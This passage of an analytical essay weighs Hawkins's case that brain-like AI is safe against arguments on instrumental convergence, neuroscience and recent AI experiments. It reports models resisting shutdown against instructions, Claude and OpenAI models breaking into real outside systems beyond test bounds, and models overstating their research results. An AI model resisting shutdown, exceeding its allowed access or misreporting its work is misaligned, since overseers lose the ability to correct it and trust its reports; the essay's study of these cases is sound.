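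In essays from 2025, Byrnes distinguished more sharply between brain-like AI and large language models. A language model picks up much of its behaviour by imitating what people have written, while a brain-like machine would learn what to do mainly from the rewards in its Judge, and so would be less likely to behave like a person. He also expected brain-like AI to need far less computing power, so that a small group might build it and have little time to correct its goals. He and Hawkins agree that it would be a different technology from today's chatbots, but Byrnes thinks it would be more dangerous.

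### Hawkins on Russell's book

Hawkins had already given his opinion of the coffee robot at a Numenta research meeting in August 2020, while discussing *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on controlling advanced AI. He took Russell to say that a machine with an objective will always find a way to keep people from stopping it, and he found that hard to believe. He said he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would stop if someone asked him to.

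Byrnes, replying on Numenta's forum, agreed that "always" was too strong. A machine would need foresight, some self-awareness and a broad understanding of its surroundings before it could interfere with its off switch, and a goal such as doing whatever its overseer wants might give it no reason to. But he thought Hawkins was wrong about when the risk arises. A machine will pursue a new goal once people have given it one, but it might foresee the change and prevent it. Byrnes suggested that a novelist halfway through a masterpiece would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write, for much the same reason as not wanting to die before finishing the book.

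Hawkins's colleague Subutai Ahmad thought that a machine that obeyed any passer-by would be very dangerous. He was right, and this is one of the problems that the repaired coffee score does not solve. Another colleague suggested that the machine should propose each plan and wait for a person to approve it. Byrnes was enthusiastic about this idea, but he knew of no way to write the code so that the proposals would never be false, manipulative or incomplete.

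One forum member argued that a robot that trips over a baby on its way to the coffee is not really intelligent, because a machine with a good enough model of the world would know not to. Hawkins's own map analogy undercuts this argument, since a good map shows where the baby is, but something else has to give the machine a reason to avoid it. Byrnes added that a machine with a single goal would still have good reason to learn about other subjects, just as someone determined to build intelligent machines might learn about venture capital.

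He also explained why anyone would give a machine one overriding goal. A struggling company might do it to earn money, and a researcher might do it to get a better result on a benchmark. Until the machine is capable enough to protect its goal, this may well be the most effective way to build it, so anyone who builds more cautiously will fall behind. This seems to me a stronger reply to Hawkins than the coffee robot, because it explains how sensible people could end up with a design he thinks no one would choose.

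### Philosophers who doubt the second claim

Several philosophers accept that machines will have goals but doubt that danger follows. Omohundro's argument was informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called it and its successors "primarily philosophical" and offered a mathematical model to support these arguments. Gallow used similar tools in *Instrumental Divergence* and reached a more sceptical conclusion.

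Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random from all possible desires. If she has *n* options, an option counts as convergent when she is more likely than 1 in *n* to choose it. Most of the goals usually called convergent fail even this weak test, including protecting her life, improving her mind and gathering resources. If she wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources only delays her. Sia is still biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later, and acts that preserve her present desires.

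The last of these is the coffee robot's reason for muting its microphone, so Gallow's result supports Hawkins less on obedience than on the seizure of resources. The result also assumes that desires are chosen at random. A machine with random desires is as likely to prefer being switched off as staying on, but almost every job a customer would pay for requires the machine to keep running.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even the bias towards keeping one's goals. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and that an agent that drops a goal does not break this rule because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about rationality, but the coffee robot mutes its microphone because it scores possible futures by its present goal. An engineer could build a robot that plans this way whether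 or not rationality requires it.

The objection that helps Hawkins most concerns how much power an agent would seek. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easily confused: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *The Superintelligent Will* moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, but an argument for catastrophe needs the third. *Will artificial agents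 pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that it predicts little unless we know the agent's final goals, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced machines would take their instructions as literally as the critics fear. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused on sensible moral grounds. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, but the reply shows that GPT-4o understood what was wrong with the plan.

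It is less clear that this would apply to the machines Hawkins wants to build. In Byrnes's diagram, the world model contains the understanding, and a Judge that understands very little does the scoring. In Thorstad's example, he has a use for money but doesn't rob the bank because he also has scruples. A machine would need something that served the same purpose as those scruples, and Hawkins proposes to leave out most of the old brain, where Byrnes thinks the human instincts for sympathy and guilt begin. Byrnes takes seriously the opposite plan of copying those social instincts into the machine, with less jealousy and more sympathy, although he says that nobody yet knows how to write the code.

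## What neuroscience and recent AI systems show

Hawkins's map and Byrnes's diagram both place a machine's knowledge and motives in separate parts. Hawkins concludes that engineers can build the knowledge and choose only a few motives to go with it. He could be wrong if thinking depends on the parts of the brain he would leave out, or if machines pick up goals that nobody chose or improve themselves faster than people can respond. There is now some evidence on each point, though much of it comes from language models, which Hawkins does not count as intelligent.

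### Whether knowledge comes apart from motivation

Hawkins's division of the brain resembles an older one by the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who traced three formations in the human brain to reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes MacLean comparing them to "three interconnected biological computers" and calls his model outdated and inaccurate. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), the psychologist Joseph Cesario and colleagues criticised psychology textbooks for teaching that evolution laid complex new structures over simple old ones, an idea neurobiologists had long since rejected.

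Reptiles have counterparts of the structures MacLean thought were new in mammals. According to *Art therapy and neuroscience*, the reptilian and mammalian versions differ in size and proportions. The supposedly old parts also kept changing. According to *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem*, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, expanded in parallel with the cortex, and the two communicate only through relays in the brainstem and thalamus.

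These findings correct Hawkins's account of brain evolution, but his safety argument doesn't depend on it, because an engineer can separate two functions whatever order they evolved in. Byrnes, for instance, accepts the criticism and divides the brain differently. He groups the cortex with the other parts that learn from scratch, including the hippocampus and some of the basal ganglia, and separates them from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the basic drives.

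The basal ganglia are a harder problem for Hawkins's argument. These clusters of neurons deep in the brain help release some movements and hold back others, and by his definition they belong to the old brain. If they also select thoughts, a machine with no equivalent might not think very well.

In *Human subthalamic nucleus activity during non-motor decision making*, Zavala, Jang and Zaghloul (2017) tested this on 18 patients having surgery for Parkinson's disease. The patients saw eight digits one at a time, each inside a square or an octagon, and had to memorise only the four inside one of those shapes. They kept still until after the last digit had disappeared. Each digit weakened a brain rhythm of 15 to 30 cycles per second in the prefrontal cortex and in the subthalamic nucleus, part of the basal ganglia. This rhythm also weakens when people move. When the patients had to ignore a digit,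 the rhythm recovered sooner in the subthalamic nucleus and in the outer side of the prefrontal cortex. The basal ganglia were therefore active in a decision about what to remember, even though there was no movement to select.

The patients had a disease that affects the basal ganglia, and a recording cannot show that the decision would fail without these structures. When patients failed to memorise a digit they should have kept, the prefrontal signal resembled the one for digits to ignore, but Zavala and colleagues found no such difference in the subthalamic nucleus. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, add evidence from scalp electrodes. Their task separately varied what people let into memory, what they took out of it and how they responded, and each kind of switch had its own signal, at partly overlapping times.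 *How children learn to understand language meanings* goes much further, presenting a theoretical model in which the basal ganglia switch every representation in the brain on and off.

Even the modest version lends some support to Byrnes's suspicion that hard thinking needs a way to abandon unproductive lines of thought. But a rule for doing so is a very limited kind of motivation that doesn't bring hunger or ambition with it, and Hawkins could allow for one without giving up much of his argument.

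Users of Numenta's software argued about this on the company's mailing list in June 2015, less than four months after the Recode essay. One doubted that most of the brain was "just scaffolding" and pointed out that birds make tools without a neocortex. Another said that Hawkins agreed, and that an isolated cortex "knows virtually nothing and can cause nothing" without structures such as the basal ganglia. A third replied that he had never seen Numenta research or plans covering any structure except the cortex. Matt Taylor, who looked after the company's open-source community, answered that nobody could do sensorimotor work, in which a system learns by moving, without structures outside the cortex. He said Numenta didn't much care whether its versions of those structures were biologically accurate.

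A programmer on the list then offered to split the work. Numenta would continue with prediction while he built a system that learned from a single signal of reward and punishment, and they could combine the two within a few years. He wanted to copy the old brain's reward system because he thought it would make the machine work better, although Hawkins had assumed that engineers would have no good reason to copy the old brain's drives.

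Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software, is the best available test of Hawkins's design. It learns an object by moving a simulated sensor over it and storing what it senses at each location. People supply the object's name and orientation during training, but Monty receives no rewards. To recognise an object later, it keeps hypotheses about which object it is sensing, the object's orientation and where the sensor is. With each movement, it adds evidence to some hypotheses and subtracts it from others.

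In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It correctly identified 98.6 per cent in orientations it had seen before and 93.0 per cent in new ones. When the researchers combined new orientations with noisy sensors and made every object the same blue, it still recognised 73.1 per cent. These are good results for a system that had seen each object from only 14 angles, and they support Hawkins's claim that a machine can learn a model of things without wanting anything. But recognising household objects is far from having a model of the world. Leadholm and colleagues call Monty "nascent". In January 2026, the team was still discussing whether to publish a paper on how Monty models objects made of other objects or to spend the time on development, according to the Thousand Brains Project's meeting summary *2026/01* (2026).

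Monty has goals in a limited sense. Each learning module contains a generator that proposes where the sensor should go next. If a mug is the module's most likely hypothesis and a soup can is the second, the module compares its models of the two and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from anything on the can. It then proposes moving the sensor to that point, which is usually on the handle. When several modules make proposals, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence. A note about the current code, *State -> Message, GoalState -> Goal*, defines a goal as a message that a learning module or sensor module outputs for the motor system.

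The goals in Monty come from the units that its designers modelled on the neocortex, which Hawkins compared to a map that has no goals. Replying to a question on its forum, *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, the project suggested that the generators may correspond to one layer of the real cortex, but called this speculative. Monty's goals are instrumental. It looks for the handle in order to identify the mug, and its designers gave it the purpose of identifying things. Hawkins's claim that a world model has no final goals still holds, but his critics worried mainly about what a machine would do to reach a goal that somebody had given it.

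The design also lacks a Judge, the part that scores plans. The same forum reply describes how modules with knowledge of different things, such as the kitchen's layout, coffee machines and power buttons, could divide up the task of making coffee and take turns controlling it. Confidence is a sensible basis for choosing where to point a camera, but a module could locate the coffee machine with high confidence and still be unable to determine whether this is a good time to use it. Leadholm and colleagues say Monty could learn from rewards, but they leave that to future research.

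### Goals that nobody wrote down

Language models also acquire knowledge before anything like a goal. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous number of documents. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but no settled aim, and will continue whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a ransom note. This gives some support to Hawkins's separation of knowledge and motives, although he denies that statistics about text amount to a world model.

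The developers then train the model to complete tasks. It might attempt the same programming problem many times while an automatic test checks its answers, and training adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. The developers choose which results to reward instead of writing a goal into the code, and training strengthens whatever behavior produced those results, including behavior the developers never thought of.

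In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether those habits could include interfering with an off switch. Its researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish described the experiment in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. They gave models a short series of easy maths problems on a computer the models could operate. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs. Two other OpenAI models also did so, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in 1.

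Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting. This fix is much like scoring the coffee robot on its owner's latest order, and it suggests that o3 resisted shutdown in order to finish the problems rather than to preserve itself.

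Palisade then tested more models and more wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to, and the rate reached 97 per cent in some cases. Ambiguity therefore explains the original result better than it explains the later ones. The models were also more likely to resist when told that they would never run again. That looks more like a wish to survive, but language models learn from many stories in which people and computers fight for their lives, and may be imitating them. If so, the models acquired the old brain's drives from human writing. A machine that learned about the world by handling objects would not pick up the fear of death in this way, so the result is little guide to how Hawkins's machines would behave.

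A more serious case involved Anthropic's Claude models. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which the models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

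Hawkins's 2015 argument left out the possibility that a model would pursue a goal from its makers past the point where they would have wanted it to stop, as these models did. Hawkins could fairly point out that people had asked the models to break into computers, and that nothing in the assessment suggests a desire for power or survival. But nobody designed them to ignore signs that the targets were real. The incidents suggest that by rewarding success and not rewarding caution enough, a developer can produce something a little like the machine Hawkins thought nobody would design.

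The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that such behaviour is less sinister than it looks, because "goal" means different things for evolved creatures and digital systems. An evolved creature has drives that hold in every situation and serve its own preservation, while a digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context, and no self to preserve. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else is unaware of the trick, but its genes benefit because moths that fool predators leave more copies of them. A language model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools anyone, so it only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love offers only the appearance of romance.

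Boudry gives Hawkins's remark about the hummingbird a better foundation by explaining that evolution has a feedback loop in which a thing's own survival is at stake, and engineering doesn't. He also agrees with Hawkins that self-replicating machines are an exception. Natural selection among such machines in the wild could eventually produce selfish ones, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

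But the argument shows more about AI systems' motives than about their safety. Boudry himself writes that a virus may not "want" to kill anyone but can still do great damage. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. That is true, and it means that models face no selection pressure to protect descendants. It also means that training can select for persistence directly. If models that push past obstacles complete more tasks, training will favour the parameters that make them do so.

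Readers of the essay raised a simpler objection. One wrote that AI systems had been mere chatbots about a year earlier but now pursued goals for about an hour, and that this time was doubling roughly every seven months. Two cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. One of the two called this functional self-preservation, which seems too strong if the models were trying to complete a task. Still, Boudry's observation that an AI nobody is using will "just sit there" is little reassurance about an AI that somebody has assigned a weekend of work.

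Hawkins's machines would learn about the world differently from these models, but they might learn what to do in the same way. The intrusions seem to depend on a general hazard of rewarding results, which is that it reinforces whatever behavior produces them. Any machine that learns from rewards faces this hazard, including Monty if its developers add reward learning, which they have left for later. If they write every goal by hand and never train on results, the evidence from language models applies much less, though writing the right goals would still be difficult.

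### Whether slow learning prevents a runaway

Hawkins argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that a machine must learn from experience, and that the world limits how fast it can gain that experience. A member of Numenta's mailing list questioned this in May 2015. He accepted that real experiments set a limit, but pointed out that scientists were already simulating how proteins fold, which greatly reduced the number of experiments they needed. Monty illustrates his point, since it learned about mugs and soup cans in a simulator, where its sensor can jump to a new position without crossing the space between. But a simulator contains only what its programmers knew to put in, so it speeds up learning about mugs much more than it speeds up discovery.

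AI research is an awkward case for Hawkins because most of its experiments run on computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

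A single doubling of research speed is not enough for an explosion. Suppose a certain amount of progress used to take a year. If AI makes research twice as fast and the effect stops there, each further step of the same size takes six months. If each step also halves the time needed for the next, the steps take twelve months, then six, then three, and any number of them fit within two years. An explosion requires something like the second pattern, at least for a while. METR's estimate is compatible with both patterns, but it is evidence against the idea that the need for experience keeps AI from speeding up its own development at all.

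Epoch AI, a research group, tested a more demanding part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

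This supports Hawkins's conclusion more than his reason for it. The two models could run experiments without waiting for the outside world, but they still failed to find a good enough idea. They also overstated their results, and a machine that misjudges its own experiments will build its next version on mistakes unless somebody checks them. The newer models' advantage counts against his conclusion, because they didn't have to rediscover a method that people had already written down. Hawkins was right that somebody has to acquire knowledge slowly, but people can do that, and a machine can absorb in training what took them years to work out.

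The differences between language models and the machines Hawkins had in mind matter less for this question, because an AI that speeds up research need not resemble the AI it helps to build. If language models can write and test software for Anthropic, engineers can also use them to write and test software for a brain-like machine, however little the models understand about mugs. A machine like Monty would still have to learn about the physical world by moving through it or through a simulation. But how long its builders had to correct its design would depend partly on how fast language models let them and their competitors produce the next version.
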